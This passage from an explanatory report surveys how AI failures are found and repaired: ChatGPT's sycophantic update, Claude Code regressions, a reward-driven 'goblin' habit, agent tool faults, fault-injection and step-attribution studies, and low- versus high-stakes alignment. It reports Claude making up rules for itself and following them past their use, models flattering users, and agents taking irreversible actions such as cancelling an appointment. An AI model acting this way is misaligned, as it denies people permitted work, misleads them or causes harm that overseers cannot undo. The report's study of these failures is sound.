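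A slower release could have reduced the number of people exposed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them during the two days of monitoring, about 25 million people would have had the flattering version, and probably enough of them would still have complained for the company to notice. A longer pause would not have helped if the company had looked only at whether users approved of the answers.

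OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Within a year of its first report, Anthropic had to publish a similar one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again traces scattered complaints to three overlapping changes:

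| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause | Cheaper and faster restarts | The deletion repeated at every turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| Strict length limits in the system prompt | Shorter answers | Programming quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

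Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Many users disliked it. The company added notices explaining how to restore the old setting, but most people kept the new default, so Anthropic restored the old one.

The second was a software bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning during a session so it can see why it made earlier changes to the code. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting all but the latest reasoning for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work with less and less record of why it had done things, and users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

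This bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

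The third change was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed the lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction at once.

Outsiders had more evidence this time because Claude Code keeps session records on the user's computer. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to study code less before editing it and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's report does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

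The changes Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent a similar episode. Again several faults overlapped, the company's tests missed them at first, and users noticed before its engineers knew the cause. But the 2025 promises mainly concerned the servers that run the models, and the new faults were in the program around the models. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly. The tests it developed after the first episode may have made this possible, although the report does not say so.

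Anthropic's new promises are better suited to the new faults. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and the company will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, with a waiting period to reveal problems. That period would have to be long enough for users to leave sessions idle and return to them, or a bug like the one in March would go unnoticed.

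### An unplanned habit and a corrected tone

OpenAI's training signals also caused another, much less harmful problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. A later analysis traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 80 times as frequent in its answers as in others.

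To find out why, the researchers compared answers to the same task with and without such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher. This explained the habit in that personality but not elsewhere. During training, mentions of creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. Later training data also included some of the model's own answers, which could reinforce the habit.

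OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit. A test for sycophancy would not have caught it. The tests OpenAI promised in 2025 can check only for known problems, and training signals can produce habits that nobody has thought to test for.

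In a later correction of ChatGPT's tone, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the previous one, released three weeks earlier, on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder version of the test from 27.2 to 22.8. It still made fewer factual errors than the model from August.

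The tests detected a regression, which OpenAI published. The company released the update anyway, presumably because it considered the change in tone worth the loss. That decision is difficult to judge because OpenAI published no comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased.

### What complaints can establish

After Codex users reported a decline in the autumn of 2025, the Codex team investigated and found no single large fault, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, the team had missed a regression that had been in the program since 1 October. The user reported its cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and the fix followed a day later. This is one person's account, but it shows that a reproducible example is more useful for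 finding a cause than a general complaint.

Asking the model what went wrong is less useful. In November 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, partly because it had admitted mistakes when they confronted it. The software founder Drew Breunig, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, objected that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

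Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied any sabotage and attributed part of the behaviour to excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful, much as the repair agent on the small robot arm kept tightening its limits. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had seen this in more than one model and in its own work. Anthropic gave no date for a fix, and until it has one, it advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

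The users had some reason for suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic had secretly restricted some answers about language-model research in Fable 5, a newly released Claude model, to keep competitors from using it to build their own models. Its earlier denials concerned other complaints, so the restriction does not contradict them, but it shows that a sudden drop in quality can also be intentional. Users could not have distinguished the restriction from a bug by looking at the answers alone. Anthropic removed the restriction after two days, admitted that hiding it had been a mistake and said it would tell users whenever it blocks or redirects a request. If it does so consistently, users will not need to report such restrictions as suspected faults.

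## Language-model agents: silent tool errors and finding the step that went wrong

A language-model agent acts on its own answers, whereas a weak answer in a chat does little harm until somebody acts on it. The agent moves appointments, edits files or pays refunds by calling tools such as a calendar service or a database, and the result of each call affects what it does next. Faults in the model service, like those at Anthropic, affect agents too, but agents also have faults in their tools and in the code that connects the tools to the model.

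The simplest agent is a loop. At step *t*, the model reads a prompt *h*ₜ, which contains the task and a record of everything so far, and chooses an action *a*ₜ. A tool carries out the action on the outside world, whose state is *s*ₜ, and returns a result *r*ₜ. The program adds the action and the result to the prompt, and the model chooses again:

*a*ₜ ~ model(*h*ₜ)

(*r*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) = tool(*a*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

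*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *r*ₜ

The sign ~ means the model samples its action, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. The loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The full record of observations, reasoning and actions is the trajectory.

### How an early mistake spreads

In the formulas, a mistake can persist in either the outside world *s* or the prompt *h*. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the example for *s*, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new time is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. The mistake is now in the clinic's calendar, and better reasoning at the next step will not restore the appointment.

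In the other example, a mistake in the prompt causes an agent handling expense claims to classify a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The later steps use this label without checking it, so the claim passes the policy check and the agent pays it. In both cases every tool call returns success, so a monitor that looks for error codes or slow responses detects neither fault.

Even when a fault produces an error message, the message may appear at a later step. Wang and colleagues show the log of a multi-agent refund system. The agent that checks the refund policy correctly decides the customer is eligible, but it labels two fields "reason" and "amount" where the next program requires "refund_reason_code" and "refund_amount". A third of a second later, the agent that issues refunds gets an error because a required field is missing. An engineer who starts from the error will look at the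 refund agent first, although the policy agent caused it.

### Faults in the code and faults in the trajectories

One way to learn which faults occur is to study what developers have repaired. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues selected 40 widely used open-source agent projects written in Python from GitHub. They collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes, filtered them by keyword and had GPT-4.1 remove items that did not concern a fault. From the remaining 13,602, they drew a random sample of 385 with the same mix of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. Two of the researchers read the sample in batches of 25, developing the categories as they read, and identified 34 types of fault in 14 groups.

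The five largest groups are:

| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and installation | 72 | A framework will not install on Windows because it needs a library that does not support Windows |
| Misread input | 59 | A function returns nothing where the next one expects a pair of values |
| Connection to the language model | 48 | A framework counts GPT-4o's tokens wrongly |
| Error handling | 47 | A program hides the error from a failed database operation |
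| The agent's control loop and state | 38 | An agent keeps running when it should stop |

Tool-calling faults are a much smaller group, with 11. The counts for all 14 groups total 370 and those for root causes total 361, so both are better read as rough proportions of the 385.

The most common root cause, with 101 faults, is mismatched data formats. A language model writes loosely structured text, but the program that receives it expects exact fields and types, as in the refund example. The next most common causes are changes to outside libraries that the agent's code depends on (79), difficulty tracking the agent's state over many steps (51) and changes in how model providers accept requests (42). For instance, one update to OpenAI's software removed a time-limit setting, and requests from a framework that still used it began to fail.

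Some symptoms indicate their cause much more reliably than others. A changed library caused 26 of 28 installation errors. But in 24 cases where an agent behaved oddly, for example by repeating itself or ignoring its role, the most common cause, the handling of state, accounted for only 12. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, and 84% said the categories covered the faults they had seen. One respondent objected that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, which the categories don't clearly cover.

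Studies that start from failed trajectories find more faults of this kind. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues read the records of systems in which several agents work together and identified 14 ways they fail. These include badly specified tasks, agents that misunderstand each other, and agents that stop without checking the result. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), Bi, Gao and colleagues list ten types of failure, such as overlooking information from an earlier step, choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning, and stopping too soon. Neither list covers Windows installation problems in much detail.

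*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses one set of categories to code 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 described in research papers. Many of those papers study what agents do on test tasks, although the papers are not raw trajectories.

| | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool failed | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misused a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
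| The agent planned badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it observed | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Failure arose while carrying out the task, for any reason | 77.3% | 30.7% |

About two thirds of the failures from each source are of types that don't match any of the 14 listed by Cemri and colleagues, though that older list divides coordination failures more finely. Li and colleagues do not conclude that planning failures are rare in practice. Developers and researchers report different things, and intermediate decisions are hard to see in a problem report, so the difference between the sources may come partly or wholly from what each one records.

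How the samples were collected supports this caution. Shah and colleagues kept only closed reports and accepted code changes, which favours problems that somebody could fix in code. If a crash occurs every time, users report it and maintainers patch it. If an agent plans a trip badly one day and well the next, maintainers have nothing to patch, and the user will probably just try again. Trajectories have the opposite bias, because an agent that fails to install produces none, and researchers normally get the software and tools working before they record any runs. A team that wants to know what will go wrong in its own system therefore needs both kinds of record.

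The same symptom can also require repairs in different places. If a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, the repair belongs in the agent or its instructions. If the request was valid but the service was down, changing the agent's instructions will not help. Li and colleagues studied 771 failures from GitHub that arose when an agent acted on its surroundings during a task, and attributed 61% to causes outside the agent. In a small sample where the fix was visible, developers made the repair outside the agent for all ten outside faults, but inside the agent for only four of the seven agent faults.

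### Breaking a tool on purpose

Problem reports show which tools fail, but they seldom show what the agent did next. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by fault injection. He took 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, in which agents manage files, trade shares, book travel and so on using simulated services, and put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. In each faulty run, the layer caused one of four faults, once:

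- a timeout, with an error message
- a missing tool, with a message that the tool was unavailable
- a renamed parameter, with a message that the tool did not recognise the agent's argument
- silent corruption, in which the call succeeded but the result was wrong.

To corrupt a result silently, the layer changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced the content of a field. For example, it might return an account balance of $1,000 as $1,400, in the usual format, while the account itself still held $1,000.

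Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human's in 86% of the 92 runs checked.

Recovery was harder to judge because agents vary so much from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task left the simulated services in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Counting every difference from a single good run as damage would have made more than a third of fault-free runs look damaged, so Kraishan used 63.3% as the baseline for the faulty runs.

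| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Three or more calls in a row to the same tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

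The agents noticed the three faults with error messages almost equally often, although each calls for a different response. They noticed silent corruption far less. Even 58.8% is probably generous, because agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Let *b* be this background rate, *d* the rate with a fault and *q* the share of faults that the agent notices because of the fault itself. If the background reports are independent of the fault, then

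*d* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*, so *q* = (*d* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For silent corruption, *q* = (0.588 − 0.268) / 0.732 ≈ 44%. For the faults with an error message, it is about 88%.

In the middle column of the table, runs with silent corruption ended in the right state nearly as often as healthy runs, but this comparison covers only the state of the services. If a user asks for an account balance and the agent wrongly answers $1,400, the account is unchanged and the run can count as recovered, even though the user may spend money based on the wrong number.

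Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan attributes this to the fact that no retry can bring back a lost tool. But he also describes the layer as letting calls after the fault behave normally, which suggests that a retry could have worked. Some agents may have believed the message and never tried the tool again. If so, a temporary outage with a misleading message reduced recovery.

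Noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery. Among runs with the same kind of fault, recovery was somewhat better when the agent noticed it, but part of that gap came from differences between models. Across all kinds of fault, 55.6% of runs ended well when the agent noticed and 55.7% when it did not. This overall comparison is misleading because the least noticed fault was also among the least harmful to the final state.

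### Whether reasoning models do better

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs. Each pair came from the same family, with one model that writes out its reasoning before it acts and one that answers directly. The reasoning models could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason. The experiment did not vary this limit, so it cannot show what effect longer reasoning would have.

| Model | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action | Final state matched |
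|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 82.0% | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 88.2% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 78.6% | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 82.5% | 65.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 67.5% | 92.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, direct | 84.0% | 74.8% | 46.6% |

On average, the reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery was about the same. Kraishan concludes that the reasoning version of a model was not the safer choice in these tests.

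That conclusion holds for recovery, but the difference in noticing may come partly from how noticing was measured. An agent counts as noticing only if it writes something that treats the result as a problem. A reasoning model could realize privately that a value looks wrong and go straight to a different action. If the judge did not see the private reasoning, this agent would appear to notice less and act more, which is the pattern in the table. The evidence is also uneven, because Qwen3 accounts for much of the difference and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a tool call as plain text, so nothing happened. None of the six models was among the strongest when the paper appeared in October 2026.

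Kraishan tested a simple remedy by adding a line to the prompt that asked the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of silent corruption barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a short warning helped, but their models only had to accept or reject a single output. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent is in the middle of a longer plan.

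Training can help with errors that the agent can see. Kraishan cites a 2025 study, *PALADIN*, that injected tool errors into recorded runs and trained agents to recover from them, which raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%. For silent faults, he recommends checking each value in ordinary software before it enters the prompt. A program can reject a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank, or flag a list that has become shorter without any deletion. Someone has to define which values are plausible, however, and the check would still miss a wrong but plausible value, such as a balance of $1,400. For important numbers, the program could make the same request twice and compare the results. This would have exposed the corruption in Kraishan's runs, which occurred only once in each, but not an outdated cache that returns the same wrong number every time.

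### Finding the decisive step

Once a run has failed, an engineer wants to know which step to blame. The last step before the failure is often the wrong one, and so is the first mistake. A more useful target is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Let *F*(*t*) be 1 if the task still fails after someone corrects step *t* and lets the agent carry on from there, and 0 if it then succeeds. The decisive step is

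*t*\* = min { *t* : *F*(*t*) = 0 }

Suppose the scheduling agent's run went as follows:

| Step | What the agent did | Would correcting this step have saved the task? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked in the wrong week | No, because it found the right week at step 2 anyway |
| 2 | Found the appointment | There was nothing to correct |
| 3 | Cancelled the appointment | Yes |
| 4 | Searched carelessly for a new time and found none | No, because there was no free time to find |
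| 5 | Told the patient that all was well | No, because the old appointment was already gone |

The first mistake is at step 1 and the failure becomes visible at step 4, but step 3 is decisive. An engineer who repairs the search at step 4 will see the same failure the next time the clinic is full.

The direct way to find *t*\* is to run the experiment that its definition describes. Agents act partly at random, so a single successful replay is weak evidence, and ten replays for each of 50 steps would take 500 runs. If the tools are real, each replay may also send real messages or cancel real appointments. Most researchers therefore ask a language model to read the trajectory and name the step.

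*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) is the starting point for work on finding the step that went wrong. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed trajectories in which people marked that step. An algorithm built the agent system in 126 of them, and people designed it in the other 58. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole trajectory at once, and also having it judge each step in order, based on the steps before it.

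Bi and colleagues later ran both methods again alongside their own program, AgentScope, which splits the question into smaller ones. It first turns the trajectory into a graph, in which each step has a short summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then tests for each of the ten types of failure separately. For instance, the agent has chosen a mismatched action if there is a step *t* such that

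not aligned(purposeₜ₋₁, actionₜ)

where a language model answers whether the action fits the purpose of the step before. Bi and colleagues call such a condition a neural invariant, since it should hold throughout a healthy run and takes a neural network to check. AgentScope collects every violation, and in a last pass it chooses the one that best explains the bad outcome.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact faulty step when the model was not given the correct solution to the agent's task. AgentErrata is Bi and colleagues' own collection of 303 trajectories.

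| Model | Method | Who&When, algorithm-built | Who&When, human-designed | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole trajectory | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 15% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole trajectory | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Step by step | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 25% | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole trajectory | 27% | 4% | 1% |
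| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Step by step | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | AgentScope | 37% | 26% | 35% |

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the two older methods found the right step in 5 to 17% of the Who&When trajectories. The best 2026 results are higher, at 37% and 26%, but even at 37%, a developer who followed the diagnosis would start at the wrong step about two times in three.

Near misses are more common. AgentScope with GPT-4o came within three steps of the right answer in 78% of the algorithm-built trajectories, compared with 70% for the same model reading the whole trajectory at once. These figures are less impressive than they sound because many of the trajectories are short. In a ten-step run, a program that always answered "step 5" would come that close whenever the mistake was anywhere from step 2 to step 8.

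AgentScope's lead is largest on AgentErrata, where Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted a failure and kept only the cases in which the task then failed. This is a sound way to ensure that the marked step was decisive. But they inserted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope tests for, which gives AgentScope an advantage it would not have on an unfamiliar fault. Knowing the list does not fully explain the lead, since a model given the list and the whole trajectory in one prompt still found the right step less than 4% of the time.

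Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about which mistake to identify. Bi and colleagues report that the people who labelled Who&When generally chose the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the failure that contributed most to the bad outcome. GPT-5.1's "wrong" answers were often later steps in the same chain of events. In the scheduling example, a labeller who chose step 1 would count the answer "step 3" as wrong. The difference matters more as agents get better at correcting themselves, because more of their first mistakes turn out to be harmless.

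AgentScope is also slow for long runs. It took about 25 seconds and seven model calls to process a four-step trajectory, and about 12 minutes and 242 calls to process one with 120 steps. That is acceptable for investigating a run afterwards but too slow to stop most agents before their next action.

### A perfect diagnosis and a small gain

Wang and colleagues tested whether finding the decisive step makes an agent much easier to repair, using small simulated workflows such as changing an order or restoring a service after an incident. They ran 32 tasks three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately changed one of the agent's decisions, for example so that it updated the wrong order or skipped a policy check. They left the other 24 unchanged.

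A run passed only if the final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe on the way. Updating the wrong order left a permanent entry in an audit record, so an agent that later put the order right could still fail on safety. Wang and colleagues then added one form of help after another:

| Help for the agent | Correct result | No unsafe action | Passed on both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
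| None | 24 | 48 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Repair after the run has failed | 95 | 48 | 48 | 16.1 |
| Repair as soon as a monitor detects a fault | 94 | 84 | 82 | 12.5 |
| The same, plus the decisive step | 96 | 84 | 84 | 11.2 |

Repairing runs afterwards corrected almost every result but could not make any unsafe run safe. Early detection reduced the number of unsafe runs from 48 to 12 because the agent stopped before it did further harm. The monitor flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones, but that sample of clean runs is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 12%.

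The program that looked for the decisive step then found it in all 72 faulty runs. This is far above the best score of 37% on Who&When, but the task was much easier. The runs were short, each contained one inserted mistake, and the program had access to the agent's stated reasons and a snapshot of the system's state. Real trajectories may contain several interacting mistakes, and the people who mark them don't always agree on which one was decisive.

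Even this perfect diagnosis raised the number of passes only from 82 to 84, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.50). The calculation behind that figure is simple. The extra information changed the outcome of two runs, both for the better. If it made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that both would go the same way is

2 × (½)² = 0.5

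A *p*-value below 0.05 would have required at least six changes, all in the same direction, since 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

Early detection left only 14 failed runs, so the experiment could show little further benefit from diagnosis. Two of these runs had a wrong result, and the diagnosis fixed both. The other 12 had an unsafe action on record, which no diagnosis could remove. Knowing the decisive step also shortened the runs by about 10%, because the agent spent less effort looking for the problem. A good diagnosis may well help more where early detection is less reliable, though a wrong one could lead the agent to change a correct step.

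Wang and colleagues used the diagnosis to rescue the current run. Developers can also use it to improve later runs, which this test did not measure. For example, a team that learns its agent often cancels before it searches can change the agent's instructions or code.

### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Recovering from a fault usually depends on checkpoints. The program running the agent regularly saves the agent's state, including its memory, intermediate results and whatever can be recorded of its surroundings. When a monitor detects a fault, the program returns to the last good checkpoint, adds a note about what went wrong and lets the agent continue. Programming agents can use version-control software such as Git for this, since it already stores earlier versions of the files.

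A rollback has to restore the prompt and the outside world together. If it restores only the files, the agent still reads its old mistake in the prompt, much as the repair agent on the small robot arm kept reading its own false diagnosis. If it restores only the prompt, the agent loses its record of what it has done and may pay the same refund twice. Even when both are included, a checkpoint can restore only what the program controls, which covers a deleted file but not an email that has already been sent.

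Whether a test counts such actions depends on how it scores agents. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives agents 224 tasks in working copies of four office services, Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the one in the wrong folder and tag the other if it mentions Argentina. A scoring program compares the complete state of the service before and after the run and lists every addition, deletion and change. The agent passes only if it made all the required changes and no others, apart from details such as timestamps.

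This is stricter than checking only whether the agent reached its goal. An agent fails if it tags the right file but also deletes an unrelated one. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 76% of the tasks, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, passed 29%. A pass rate alone does not show whether the failed runs left something out or did something extra.

Because the comparison covers only the beginning and the end, it misses mistakes that the agent has fully undone. If an agent gives a meeting the wrong title and then changes it back, the comparison will show no difference. Some mistakes are harder to undo. If the agent deletes the meeting and creates a new one with the same title, the new entry will normally have a different identifier. The comparison will then show one deletion and one addition, and the run will fail.

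Some irreversible mistakes leave no trace in the comparison. Suppose the agent posts a confidential figure in the wrong Slack channel and deletes the message a minute later. The run can pass because the channel is back to its earlier state, but in a real company ten people may have read the message. Pysklo and colleagues also leave notifications out of their copies, on the grounds that the agent never sees them. That is reasonable for testing whether agents complete office work. Wang and colleagues' permanent record of unsafe actions is better for judging whether an agent is safe to leave alone with a company's calendar, because a guest who has received a cancellation may already have made other plans.

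In the 12 runs that still could not be repaired in Wang and colleagues' test, the agent took an irreversible action before the monitor's next check. More frequent checkpoints would not have helped if the harm was complete within one step. Such an action has to be checked after the agent chooses it and before the tool carries it out. For the scheduling agent, a few lines of ordinary code would be enough to block any cancellation unless the clinic has already confirmed a new appointment. This rule works whichever earlier step went wrong, and it does not depend on the model detecting an error.

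Not every irreversible action has such a clear rule. A program cannot easily tell whether an email is a mistake, and asking a person to approve every action would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. Asking only about the irreversible ones is more practical. If a proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *k* of the wrong ones, and an uncaught mistake costs *H*, a review that costs *c* pays for itself when

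*pkH* > *c*

If one refund in 100 is wrong, each wrong refund costs the company $200, and a reviewer catches 90% of them, then reviewing a refund saves $1.80 on average. That is worth doing if a review takes a minute of someone's time, but not if it takes ten. Developers can also make actions easier to undo, for example by holding outgoing emails for five minutes or moving deleted files to a folder the agent cannot delete from.

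## How rare and dangerous failures are handled differently

Engineers found most of the faults in the earlier cases because the faults kept recurring. A failure that occurs once in ten million missions gives them almost no cases to count, and if it kills someone, they cannot wait for a second. They also can't rely on a good record, because a long run without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

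### What a clean record proves

Suppose each mission fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* missions all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

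*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a certain complication. Zero cases in 300 operations is still consistent with a complication rate of 1%. The approximation works for *n* above about 30.

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that occurs once in 10 million missions, a team needs 30 million missions without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the team needs about 47 million missions to support the same claim.

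*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

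Fleets have grown since then. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and at that pace they would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. Injury rates are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles are enough for a comparison. But each software change makes the miles driven before it weaker evidence about the current system.

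An engineer who believes that a new version differs little from the old one can count part of the old record. If that part is treated as *m* extra clean missions, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* + *m*). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly, because bounds chosen to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Choosing *m* is difficult, however. Someone who counted all of Waymo's encounters with school buses from before the August 2025 update would have set the limit for the new version far too low.

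The rule also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble future ones, so repeated passes through one construction site count for little.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The repair loop depends on learning from the first failures. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), explains when this is acceptable. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it then learns from what went wrong. The total harm stays small, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult situations.

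In Christiano's formal version, *ρ* is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome, *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the first of them, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, to the order of

*ρk*√*T*

The average shortfall per decision is then on the order of *ρk* / √*T*, so it halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before retraining, and it must be small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a warehouse arm can break at most $20 of goods in one pick and engineers retrain it every 1,000 picks. Then *ρk* is $20,000, which a large warehouse can afford to lose. For a car that can kill a pedestrian, *ρ* is so large that no realistic retraining schedule makes the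 product small. Christiano acknowledges that the proof covers only simple, convex training problems. He says he expects a similar result for neural networks but cannot prove it.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one with both an ordinary measure of performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that must not happen even once in use. Training does not prevent such failures by default, because a sufficiently rare one may never come up.

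Faults stay low-stakes only if someone notices the harm. In several of the earlier cases, nobody did for some time. Anthropic took weeks to connect users' complaints with its serving bugs, and an agent that reports a false account balance gives no sign of trouble. Noticing also requires the right measure. OpenAI's user ratings went up when ChatGPT flattered people, so retraining on those ratings would have made the fault worse. Christiano describes an extreme version, in which safeguards prevent any sudden large change but AI systems still make things worse through many small steps that people don't understand. The combined result can be disastrous even though each decision is low-stakes.

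The harm also has to stay small or reversible until the repair arrives. Waymo's repair for closed lanes took 42 days to reach every car, and its repair for hand signals took 182. During that time, every car in the fleet was making decisions with the same fault, so *k* has to include all of them. An interim restriction or a rollback can shorten this period considerably, but neither helps with an irreversible action, such as an agent's email to the wrong person.

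The same system can have both low-stakes and high-stakes failures. The operator of a driverless car service can learn from thousands of trips in which a car took a slow route, but it can't learn in the same way from cars that hit children beside school buses.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Teams that cannot wait for a failure to occur can search for one. The trade publication GlobalSpec, covering the RAND report, listed simulators, accelerated testing and scenario testing among the alternatives to road tests. Even 30 million random simulated drives may produce only a few crashes, so the simulator has to concentrate on drives that come close to a crash.

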